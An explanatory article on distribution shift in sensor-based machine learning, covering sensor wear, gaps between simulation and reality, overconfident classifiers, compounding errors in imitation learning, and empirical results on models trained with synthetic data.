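# When training data and operating data differ: simulation, sensor wear and model reliability

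## How can a model pass its tests and fail in service?

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistical pattern of the data that developers use to train a machine-learning model and that of the data the model receives in service. It matters a great deal for models that rely on sensors, such as the cameras of a driverless car, the vibration gauges on a pump or the scanners in a hospital. One source of shift in these systems is simulation. Developers often train on simulated data because real data can be expensive or dangerous to collect, but a simulation always omits some features of the real world. Another source is sensor ageing, since a five-year-old camera may no longer produce quite the same images as a new one did during training. In both cases, a model can score well in every test its developers ran and then make far more mistakes in use.

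### Training and testing

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. It takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns an output, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". During training, a program runs the model on examples with known right answers, called labels, and gradually adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The parameters usually stay fixed after training. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs.

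A model could do well on its training examples merely by fitting their quirks, so developers hold some examples back. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual split of a labelled collection into a training set used to fit the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set used only at the end. If the model gets 98% of the test set right, it has learned patterns that hold beyond its training examples.

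All three sets come from the same pool of images, so the test shows only how well the model handles new images like those in the pool. If every image in the pool came from a new camera in dry weather, the 98% is an estimate for new cameras in dry weather. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who work for the car parts maker DENSO, point out that training and test data resemble each other because they share a source, but developers either don't know how closely these data match the operating data or assume that they do. Adding another million dry-weather images to the test set would make the dry-weather estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how the model performs in rain.

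The problem is also hard to detect once the model is in service. The data arrive without labels, as Castro and colleagues point out, so there is often nothing to check the model's answers against.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of an input with an answer, and distribution shift means that P(x, y) in service differs from P(x, y) in training. One can split the joint distribution in two ways:

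P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The probability of seeing input x with right answer y can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer once x is known. P(y) is how often each answer is right, and P(x | y) is how the inputs are distributed when y is the right answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts the kinds of shift by which of these terms changes.

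In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose developers train a pedestrian detector on daytime images and the car then drives at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a model might use vibration readings to flag cracked pump bearings. If one pump in a hundred had a crack in the training data and one in ten has a crack in an ageing fleet, the model will make more errors than necessary, even though a cracked bearing vibrates as it did before. The model still treats a borderline reading as probably harmless, although the higher rate of cracks makes that reading more likely to mean a crack.

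Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the right answer for a given input. For example, suppose an oven's temperature gauge has drifted to read three degrees high. A reading of 200 used to mean that the oven had reached its limit. The same reading now means that the oven is at 197, so the right answer is to carry on heating.

Researchers do not always use these names in the same way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call label shift "prior probability shift", found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), which is close to the opposite of the common usage. They also set aside cases in which both pieces of a split change at once, because these were too hard to solve at the time. If there is no limit on how training and service may differ, a model's performance in service can be arbitrarily bad, and theory is of little use. The problem is more tractable for physical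 sensors, because engineers know something about how the change happens.

### What a reading depends on

A sensor's reading has two ingredients, which one can write as

x = m(z, s)

Here z is the state of the world in front of the sensor, such as who is on the road, how wet the road is and where the sun is, and s is the state of the sensor, including the clarity of the lens, the sensitivity of each pixel and the angle of the mount. The physical measurement process, m, turns z and s into the numbers x, which are all the model receives. The right answer depends on z and not on s, since the lens doesn't affect whether a pedestrian is in the road.

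The idea goes back to Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Storkey described a hidden quantity that one observes only through a map that can change between training and use. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) uses a very similar equation and the term "measurement shift". It groups lighting with the camera. When the concern is ageing, it makes more sense to count light as part of z, because a dark street and a worn lens need different repairs.

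A model trained on real data from a new sensor is fitted to readings of the form m(z, s₀), where s₀ is the sensor's condition when new. Wear changes that condition, and after some years the same scene produces a different reading, m(z, s₁). A simulator replaces m with an approximation, m̂, so its reading for the scene, m̂(z, s₀), also differs from a real sensor's. In both cases the model is fitted to one map from world to reading and then receives readings from another. The differences can also add up. A model trained in simulation and then run for years on one car was fitted to m̂(z, s₀) but works on m(z, s₁). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at Bosch, includes both problems in a list of fourteen safety concerns, with sensor ageing under shift over time and synthetic data under "domain mismatch".

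Unlike sensor wear, which doesn't change the scene, a simulator also approximates the scene itself, z, because simulated scenes contain only what somebody put into them. Correcting the camera would not fix this problem, which also affects VisDA-C, a benchmark that trains models on synthetic images and tests them on real ones. According to Eastwood and colleagues, its "person" class contains only two synthetic people, rendered from various angles and in various light, and models tend to exploit peculiarities of those two figures instead of the general shape of a person.

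Whether a change in s counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends largely on whether the new readings could be mistaken for old ones. A hazy lens produces blurred images unlike any in the training set, but a blurred pedestrian is still a pedestrian, so this is covariate shift. The drifting oven gauge produces ordinary numbers that now mean something else, which is concept shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list blurred cameras under covariate shift, which seems right. They also include a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. By their own definition that looks like concept shift, since "40 degrees" requires a different answer on each scale. The distinction has some practical importance because a blurred image looks odd by itself, while an oven reading of 200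 looks normal even when the gauge has drifted.

### Rare inputs and absent inputs

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the conditions that occur in service. It is never complete because the input space, the set of all inputs a model could receive, is too large for any data set to fill. For example, there are 256 to the power of a million possible images with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey.

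Inputs that were rare in training cause different problems from inputs that were absent. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. Some European signs are so uncommon that they appear in only a few training images. Chinese signs appear in none, and the car isn't designed to handle them. But training data can also lack inputs that the designers did intend the car to handle. It is ordinary for a car to have a camera with six years of wear, but a data set recorded with new cameras won't contain images from one.

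Rare conditions have little influence on training because standard methods minimize the average error and count each example equally. Test results for these conditions are also imprecise. If a condition makes up 0.1% of a test set of 10,000 images, it appears in only ten, and one more mistake among them raises the estimated error rate for that condition by ten percentage points. A developer can at least notice that there are too few images and collect more. If a condition is absent from both the training and test sets, nothing in the data shows that it is missing, so somebody has to think of it independently.

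A network may well be right about an input unlike any in its training data, as Abrecht and colleagues note, but errors become more likely if it regularly receives such inputs.

### Why the answer still sounds confident

One might hope that a model would decline to answer when an input is unlike its training data. By default nothing in the calculation checks for that. A classifier, meaning a model that picks from a fixed list of answers, multiplies and adds the numbers in the input until it has a score for every answer on the list. Any image of the right size will yield scores. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores f₁ to f_K into positive shares that sum to 1:

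share of answer k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

A classifier divides 100% among its possible answers, and engineers commonly read the largest share as the model's confidence. If the only answers are "car", "lorry" and "cyclist", with no option for "none of these", the classifier has to divide the full 100% among those three even if the image shows a horse.

The model can also be highly confident in its answer when the input is far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, a very common design in which a unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of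 the input. A straight line going outward eventually crosses its last boundary and stays in one region. There the scores change at constant but different rates, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. With two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther out. This holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two answers have identical weights in the region.

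Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs inputs that can grow without bound. Every real sensor has a largest reading, just as a pixel cannot get brighter than full white. The theorem therefore shows a tendency of the design but does not establish how a model will behave on images from a particular camera.

For images, another cause of failure may matter more. A network's final layer works on a compressed set of features, and quite different inputs can end up with similar ones. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on software that picks medical terms out of clinical text, cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues, who found this overlap a more important cause of failure than runaway scores. Suppose haze on a lens wipes out the edges that mark a pedestrian. The final layer may then receive much the same features as it would for an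 empty road, and the network outputs "empty road" with the confidence it normally gives empty roads.

Designers can limit how far confidence rises on inputs unlike the training data. In an older type of network, scores fade with distance from the training examples, so an input far from them gets nearly equal confidence for every answer. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra answer to the list keeps confidence from growing arbitrarily high. The wider problem remains open, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) starts from the observation that classifiers can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. A high confidence figure is therefore poor evidence that the training data covered the input.

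### What the average hides

Suppose a model errs on 2% of covered inputs and on 40% of uncovered ones, and let u be the uncovered share of all inputs. Then

total error = (1 − u) × 2% + u × 40%

A test set from the same source as the training data has u = 0, so the measured error is 2%. If u rises to 5% in service, the total error becomes 1.9% + 2.0% = 3.9%. The test result would still be 2% even if the error on uncovered inputs were 90%.

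The uncovered inputs cause the whole increase in error from 2% to 3.9%, though the decline looks mild in the overall figure. Out of 10,000 inputs, the 9,500 covered ones produce 190 errors and the 500 uncovered ones produce 200, so one input in twenty accounts for more than half of the errors. The total would also be 3.9% if the model had become slightly worse at everything, but that fault would need a different fix.

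The 200 errors are also not spread evenly. Suppose a hundred cars drive equal distances, and five have cameras so worn that their images fall outside what the training data covered. The fleet's overall error rate is 3.9%, but ninety-five cars have a rate of 2% and the other five have a rate of 40% on every trip until somebody replaces the camera. One wrong frame in fifty may do little harm if the next frame corrects it, but errors in two of every five frames, all day, are much harder to correct for.

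The split into covered and uncovered is a simplification, because coverage comes in degrees and wear moves a sensor's readings away from the training data gradually. The split still shows that the two problems differ in timing, since a simulator's omissions can put u above zero on the first day of service and wear can raise it from there.

Kuwajima and colleagues say that the worst case matters more than the average in safety-critical systems, and they suggest setting separate requirements for each operating condition. In their example, the expected inputs are 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and each condition has its own target, such as recognizing 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% by night. A model that does badly on rainy nights then fails its specification even if its overall recognition rate is high. The conditions in the example cover weather and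 time of day, but not the age of the camera.

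## What does a simulator leave out?

A developer who sets a target for rainy nights also needs images of rainy nights, and a simulator is often the cheapest source. A simulator is a program that computes how part of the world behaves and what a sensor there would record. Developers can use its output to train a model, test it, or both.

### Why developers simulate

Simulated data can be far faster to produce than real data. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites a robotics project that produced 780,000 simulated movement sequences in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

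Simulation also lets developers test events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing to show with statistical confidence that a driverless car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. In a simulator, a developer can test a child running into the road ten thousand times without harming anyone, and can repeat the same moment with a wetter road or a faster car.

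The labels are also exact. Somebody has to outline each pedestrian in a real photograph by hand, which is slow and produces mistakes. A simulator places the pedestrian in the scene itself, so it can output the outline, distance and speed without error. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a project that used the driving simulator CARLA to produce automatically labeled images of rare street objects, such as fire hydrants.

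The labels are only exact for the simulated image, however. A real camera might have recorded something different.

### The parts of a simulation

A simulator computes a reading from the state of the world, z, and the state of the sensor, s, using the approximate measurement process m̂. If the model also acts, as in a robot or a car, the simulator needs a rule for how the world changes after each action. Let t count time steps and let a be the action. Then

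z at step t+1 is drawn from P̂(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)

x_t = m̂(z_t, s₀)

The simulator's developers must also choose the scenes in which each run starts and a rule for deciding whether it succeeded. *Physical AI* classifies the simulation-to-reality gap by these four parts: dynamics (P̂), observation (m̂), distribution (the starting scenes and tasks) and objective (the success rule).

Other classifications use different categories. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has one category for motors and their controllers and another for system design, which includes communication delays and safety stops. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies of driving tests, use six components: the road scenario, other road users, perception, localization (estimating the car's own position), actuation, and the control computer with its software.

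Aljalbout and colleagues also separate how much the two environments differ from how much a model's performance differs between them. A large difference between the environments may do no harm if the model doesn't depend on what differs. For example, a robot that sorts boxes by shape may work well in a warehouse even if the simulator had the wrong colour for the walls.

### Appearance and sensors

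Simulated objects are often simpler than real ones, partly to save computing time. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that low-resolution shapes and generic materials lose fine texture and reflections, and a missing or crude background can make the lighting unrealistic. If a simulator gives every road the same matt surface, for example, a detector trained in it gets no examples of headlamps reflected on wet asphalt, and may classify a reflection as another vehicle.

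Even a perfectly simulated scene needs a realistic camera model to produce realistic images. Many fast simulators use an ideal pinhole camera, which has no lens and so produces no flare or colour fringes. They also omit rolling shutter, a distortion that makes a lamp post appear to lean as the car drives past, because the camera reads its rows of pixels one after another. Real cameras blur moving objects and take a moment to adjust their exposure when a car leaves a tunnel. If the simulator exposes every frame correctly, the training data contain none of the washed-out frames that a real camera records at the tunnel exit.

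Noise is the random variation in a sensor's readings. Aljalbout and colleagues say that many simulators add noise of a fixed strength to every reading. Real noise varies with temperature, lighting and motion, and errors at one moment are often related to errors at the next. A model that has learned to average out independent errors will do worse when ten consecutive readings are wrong in the same direction.

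Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, has a similar problem. CARLA traces a straight ray from the sensor to the nearest surface. A real pulse spreads out, and how much of it comes back depends on the surface's material and the angle of impact. A black car may reflect so little light that some pulses never return, leaving holes in the data. If every simulated pulse that hits an object returns, a model can learn that a hole means empty space.

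A simulator may also leave out sensor delays. Its readings are then current, while a real reading may be a tenth of a second old. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres in that time.

### Physics

The approximate rule P̂ matters for models that act. Aljalbout and colleagues list batteries among the things simulators rarely model. A battery's voltage falls under load, so the motors deliver less force. A robot that learned to jump in simulation with a full battery may not jump far enough when its real battery is cold or old. Simulators also typically leave out how parts wear, loosen and heat up.

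Contact between objects is especially hard to compute. MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, lets touching objects overlap slightly because this makes the equations easier to solve. The overlap is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* notes that in a tight fit, a simulated part can slide into place where the real one would jam.

People are even harder to simulate, and simulators usually represent them with fixed movement patterns and simple reactions. If every simulated pedestrian waits at the kerb for cars to pass, a driving model can learn to keep going whenever it detects someone at the kerb.

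### Scenes, starting states and success

A simulator can leave out too much even when everything it includes is accurate. *Physical AI* describes hand-built scenes as few and tidy. Rooms made by one recent automatic generator contain about 71 objects each, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier generators, so a robot trained in the older rooms had seen little clutter. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, also lists background complexity and scene composition among the differences between synthetic and real images.

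A simulator can also leave out difficulties through the way it starts and ends each run. If a simulated robot always starts with its hand directly above a cup, it never practises reaching around a bottle to get there. Some simulators restart the run as soon as an object slips, which saves time but gives the robot no chance to learn to recover.

Finally, the success rule may reward the wrong thing, which better images or physics would not correct. *Physical AI* gives the example of a rule that counts an insertion as successful when the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, a driving simulator that counts every trip without a collision as a success would include one in which the car passed ten centimetres from a cyclist.

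Researchers have studied some of these gaps much more than others. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 84 addressed only perception and 51 addressed only the road scenario. None focused mainly on localization, although seven included it among their more specific targets. There is no obvious reason to think that simulated position estimates are accurate enough to go unchecked.

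### How a model comes to depend on the simulator

Training adjusts a model's parameters to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not that pattern exists outside the simulator. Suppose a simulator draws pedestrians with perfectly sharp edges against a slightly soft background. A network can then detect pedestrians by their sharp edges, which is easier than learning the many shapes that people take. This cue is missing from real images, where the lens blurs people and background alike. Repeated textures cause the same problem if, say, the simulator uses only three fabrics, all of them exclusively for clothing.

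*Empowering Bridge Digital Twins by Bridging the Data Gap* (2025) describes a model trained on synthetic data and checked on real data. Accuracy on the training data rose steadily and stayed fairly high, but on real data it fluctuated, and the overlap between predicted and true regions remained low. The paper attributes this to noise, artefacts and details of shape and texture found only in the synthetic data. That is plausible, but the same results could appear if the synthetic data had left out some kinds of bridge.

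Models that learn by trial and error can also exploit faults in the simulated physics. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts the model towards those that earn a higher score. If a rounding error gives a foot an extra push whenever it sinks slightly into the floor, the training will favour a gait that makes the foot sink. *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful runs with smaller time steps and tighter numerical tolerances, and discarding any behaviour that stops working. This would expose the rounding error but not a missing battery model, because the more precise simulation lacks one too.

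### Why simulated tests miss the problem

Test images from the same simulator have the same clean edges, so the model passes because the cue still works.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove a general version of the point for classifiers with two possible answers. They assume covariate shift, meaning that only the inputs differ between synthetic and real data. They compare the best possible classifier with a copy that gives the opposite answer on every input the synthetic source could not produce. The two agree on all synthetic data, so no score computed from such data can tell them apart, even with an infinite supply. Yet the copy does as badly as possible on the real inputs that the source could not produce. This can happen even when the synthetic and real inputs are very close by a standard measure of distance.

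The proof requires a model flexible enough to switch its answers in this way. To see whether one exists in practice, Odunlami and colleagues used four image generators to make 32,200 synthetic counterparts of real photographs. They deliberately built a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images but 99.25% of the real ones. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce a classifier like this. Among the ordinarily trained networks they tested, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones.

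A good simulated score is therefore some evidence of real performance, but it cannot rule out a serious failure. Odunlami and colleagues can still give a guarantee if neither the classifier's scores nor the probabilities of the right answers can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. The guarantee depends on how often a real input lies too far from the synthetic data, which a developer cannot estimate without real inputs.

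Real test data are not always available. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) mentions an industrial collection of more than a million synthetic images whose makers have not released the matching real test set.

If a simulator is easier than real driving, it hides failures, and a dangerous car can go into service. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this "false confidence". They use "false alarms" for simulated failures that would not happen on a real road, which waste engineers' time.

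### Absent or wrong?

A lidar model trained in simulation may fail in snow because the simulator never produced snow, in which case the developer should add it. Or the simulator may have produced snow but let the laser pulses pass through the flakes, whereas real flakes reflect some of the pulses and create false points in the air. In that case, adding more of the same snow would reinforce the wrong pattern, and the developer instead needs to measure a real lidar in real snow and correct the simulator's sensor model.

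A condition that the simulator gets wrong can be harder to notice than one it leaves out. If the simulator models snow incorrectly, a checklist of training conditions will still include snow, even though the model has never received the readings that real snow produces.

If a model fails mostly on objects or layouts that the simulator never contained, those omissions are probably the cause. If it fails in conditions that were common in training, the simulator more likely reproduced those conditions inaccurately. Engineers can check by sending the same commands to the simulated and real machines and comparing the responses, or by comparing sensor readings from matching scenes.

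A wrong simulation may need a corrected number or an added mechanism. Measurements can supply a better value if the simulated friction is too low, but no friction value will make up for a missing model of a twisting cable. An adjusted friction value might still match a few test movements by accident, so *Physical AI* advises testing the corrected simulator at speeds and loads outside the data used to fit it.

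The book describes a hypothetical case in which robots open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots reach the handle and grasp it correctly, but the pull stalls. Engineers rebuild the kitchen in simulation, where the robot reaches the handle in the same way but opens the drawer easily. Because the simulation reproduces the approach but not the stall, they suspect the simulated drawer rather than the camera or the grasp. They pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulator left out. They add both to the simulation, fit the forces to the measurements, retrain the robot, and test it on held-out drawers at that site and elsewhere.

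The soft-close drawer could count as a missing type of drawer or as a drawer with the wrong physics, but adding a thousand more kitchens with freely sliding drawers would not have helped in either case.

### When one error leads to the next

A driving model's steering determines what its camera sees next, so one mistake can lead to another, which doesn't happen when a model labels a fixed set of photographs. Suppose the model learned from a driver who always kept to the centre of the lane. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the left, the camera view is unlike anything in training, the next steering command is more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift farther. Tests on recorded drives miss this because the recording continues down the centre of the lane whatever the model does.

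Assume that at each step there is a 1% chance of leaving the states that the training data cover. The chance of staying within them for 100 steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of having left at some point is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

At ten decisions a second, that is ten seconds of driving.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true because risk often comes in clusters. If one trip in ten is foggy and has a 10% chance of departure at each step, while the other nine have none, the average is still 1% at the first step. But almost every foggy trip leaves the covered states within 100 steps and no clear trip does, so the total is about 10% rather than 63%. A small drift can have the opposite effect by making a larger one more likely, which raises the figure. The calculation also ignores recovery, so it counts a car that wandered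 briefly and returned to the centre together with one that left the road.

### Why error can grow with the square of the task

Theorists have studied the problem most closely in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell gave a well-known bound in 2010, which *Physical AI* restates. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the model's chance of choosing a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits.

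The chance that the first mistake occurs at any particular step is at most ε. After it, the model may be in a state that no demonstration covered, and the argument allows for the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t can therefore add at most T − t + 1 to the cost. Summing over all steps gives

extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows roughly as εT². With ε at 0.1%, the bound is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200. Doubling the length quadruples it. If each mistake cost only a single step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

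This bound is a worst case, and many tasks do much better because mistakes are easy to correct. DAgger, a method published by Ross and colleagues in 2011, makes use of this. It lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. Under the assumptions of its analysis, and after enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error on the states visited while collecting the data, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's remaining cost. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If one wrong step sends a robot over a ledge, u can be as large as T, and the bound then grows with T² again.

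DAgger needs an expert that can say what to do in any state the learner reaches. In a simulator, this can be another program with access to the exact positions and forces. People find it hard to say what a robot should have done when they weren't controlling it, so some developers let a person take over when the robot goes wrong and record the correction.

The squared bound is also of little use when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. A learner almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so ε is close to 100% even if every angle is only slightly off. A more useful measure is how far a small difference can grow. A one-millimetre deviation that grew by 5% at each step would exceed 13 centimetres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems error grows exponentially with task length, and that longer demonstrations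 don't prevent it. Growth is milder when the actions come from a fixed list. For such actions, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites 2024 work by Foster and colleagues showing that a different training objective can remove the harmful dependence on length.

These results can occur without a faulty simulator, since a model can drift away from its demonstrations even if they were all recorded on the real machine. A simulator with the wrong friction adds another error at every step. Reinforcement learning in simulation lets a model make mistakes during training and practice recovering from them, but the simulator also computes what happens after each mistake, so a robot may become good at recovering from simulated slips and still drop a real cup that slides faster.

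## How well do models trained in simulation work on real data?

Some models trained in simulation lose nearly all their skill on real data, some lose about a third of it, and a few do as well as models trained on real data.

### Fruit on a table

In *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, Hutter-Mironovova (2026) trained the same fruit detector on real photographs, on simulated images, and on both. The detector, YOLOv8s, draws a box around each fruit and identifies it as one of seven kinds. Hutter-Mironovova tested every version on the same two sets of 100 real photographs. The first set showed plastic fruit on the same background as the real training images, and the second showed real fruit on a new background.

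The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a detector finds more of the fruit and makes fewer false detections. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Training images | Plastic fruit, familiar background | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 100 real | 0.983 | 0.703 |
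| 1,000 simulated | 0.626 | 0.565 |
| 5,000 simulated | 0.656 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 simulated + 50 real | 0.974 | 0.747 |
| 5,000 simulated + 50 real | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 simulated + 100 real | 0.983 | 0.743 |
| 5,000 simulated + 100 real | 0.984 | 0.680 |

Training on simulated images alone lowered the score on the first test by about a third. Using five times as many simulated images raised that score slightly but lowered the score on the second test.

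Adding 50 real images to the simulated ones recovered almost all of the loss. These scores don't really support Hutter-Mironovova's conclusion that synthetic data can substantially reduce the need for hand-labelled images. On both tests, the detector scored slightly higher when trained on the 50 real images alone than when simulated images were included. With 100 real images, adding 1,000 simulated ones raised the second score from 0.703 to 0.743, but adding 5,000 lowered it to 0.680. The paper reports no repeat runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. A newer detector, YOLO26s, scored 0.804 on the second test when trained on the same 50 real images, a bigger gain than any simulated data produced.

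All the detectors, including the "simulated only" ones, started from parameters already trained on COCO, a large collection of real photographs that includes apples, bananas and oranges. The "simulated only" detectors might have done worse without that start.

### An agent that plays Breakout

The loss can be much larger when a model has to act. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a benchmark for reinforcement learning on connected devices, using the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. They compared three systems:

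- In simulation, the agent (the model that plays) receives the game's picture directly, and the game waits for each move.
- In the camera system, the agent receives the picture from a camera pointed at the screen, but the game still waits.
- In the full system, the game runs on a second computer at normal speed whether or not the agent has moved, and the agent sends its moves through an emulated keyboard.

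They trained one agent in each system for 10 million steps and tested it on 100 games. They also tested the simulation-trained agent in the other two systems. Their scale is the human normalised score:

score = (agent's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

The simulation-trained agent's median result in Breakout was 336 points in simulation and 2 points in the full system. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, these results are 11.6 and 0.01. The scale uses the usual reference values for Breakout, which are 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a human.

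Zhou and colleagues define the gap using the average of the middle half of the scores, to limit the effect of unusual games. That average was 11.61 in simulation, 0.006 with the camera and 0.02 in the full system, which gives a gap of 11.6. The agent's median score was also below 0.03 in both real systems, but its plain average with the camera was slightly higher, at 0.032.

The gap of 11.6 is so large partly because the agent was far better than a human in simulation. An agent at human level in simulation could have failed just as completely in the full system and had a gap of only about 1. The full system is also harder to play. An agent trained in it for the same number of steps reached only 0.49. The simulation-trained agent scored about 0.47 less than that, and this difference is more useful to a developer choosing where to train. Training took 19.1 days in the full system and 0.3 days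 in simulation.

The camera alone ruined the agent's play. Delay was not a factor, because the game in that system still waited for the agent's moves. The camera image was somewhat darker, blurrier and more distorted than the original, with slightly different colours, but a human could still have played from it. The experiment covers one game and one learning method, so other agents may be less affected.

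### Is the gap larger than the noise?

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, compared two public versions of TransFuser, a driving network that uses cameras and lidar. Both have the same architecture, but one was trained on data from the CARLA simulator and the other on real driving data. The researchers gave both the same real recordings from four cities, then darkened or compressed the images and measured how far each planned path moved. The simulation-trained version's path moved 1.5 to 4.9 times as far as the other's. Each of its plans also differed from the one before by 8.6 to 10.3 times as much.

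These numbers measure how steady a model's output is when the images change, not how accurate it is. A model that did not use its camera images at all would give the same output when they got darker, but it would drive very badly.

A second pair of models, both versions of a network called UniAD, gave a ratio of only 1.13. UniAD carries information from one frame to the next, and the simulation-trained version's output varied more between repeated runs than it did in response to the altered images. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about simulation. If darkening the images moved a plan by 10 centimetres on average, but rerunning the unaltered images moved it by 12, nobody could tell whether the darkness had any effect. Engineers need to measure the variation between identical runs first, and count a gap only if it is clearly larger than that variation.

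Training is another source of variation because it starts from random numbers, controlled by a setting called the seed, and two seeds can produce quite different models from the same data. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot-arm models trained on real demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, one seed gave a model that succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and another gave a model that succeeded in none. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed's model succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and the second's in 7, but the second's succeeded in only 2 when tested again six days later. If one of these models had been trained in simulation, it would have been easy to attribute the difference to the simulator.

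Some gaps are clearly larger than this variation. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports on networks that estimate a spacecraft's orientation from an image. One configuration, trained on unaltered synthetic images, had an average error of about 60 degrees on new synthetic images, about 100 degrees on real laboratory images under soft light, and 112 to 117 degrees on real images under a lamp imitating the sun. Guessing would give about 126 degrees. Errors on the same type of image differed by no more than about 6 degrees between seeds. Two of the three runs retrained only the network's output layers, so retraining the whole network might produce more variation, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 40 degrees.

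### Where simulated data were enough

In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft trained networks only on 100,000 computer-generated faces. The networks located points such as the corners of the eyes, and labelled each pixel as skin, hair, nose and so on. On real photographs, they were about as accurate as networks trained on real images.

The newer *DAViD* (Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to whole bodies with about 300,000 synthetic images. Its models estimate the distance and orientation of the surface at each pixel, and they separate people from the background. The paper reports that they are about as accurate on real images as much larger models and need a fraction of the computing to train and run.

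Several conditions probably made this possible. The researchers built their synthetic people from detailed scans of real people, and varied the faces, expressions, hair, clothes and lighting. All faces have much the same structure, so a good generator can cover a large part of what a camera will record. The 2021 team also heavily distorted the training images to imitate the faults of real cameras. The fruit simulator, by comparison, used publicly available 3D models.

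The choice of task also helps, because exact simulated labels are most useful where people can't label well by hand, such as marking how far away every strand of hair is.

People labelling a photograph may mark the edge of the jaw in a slightly different place from where a simulator puts it. Wood and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network on real labels to translate from one convention to the other. Without it, some correct answers would have counted as errors. "Synthetic data alone" describes the images that trained the main network, but the scans and the translation step both drew on real data.

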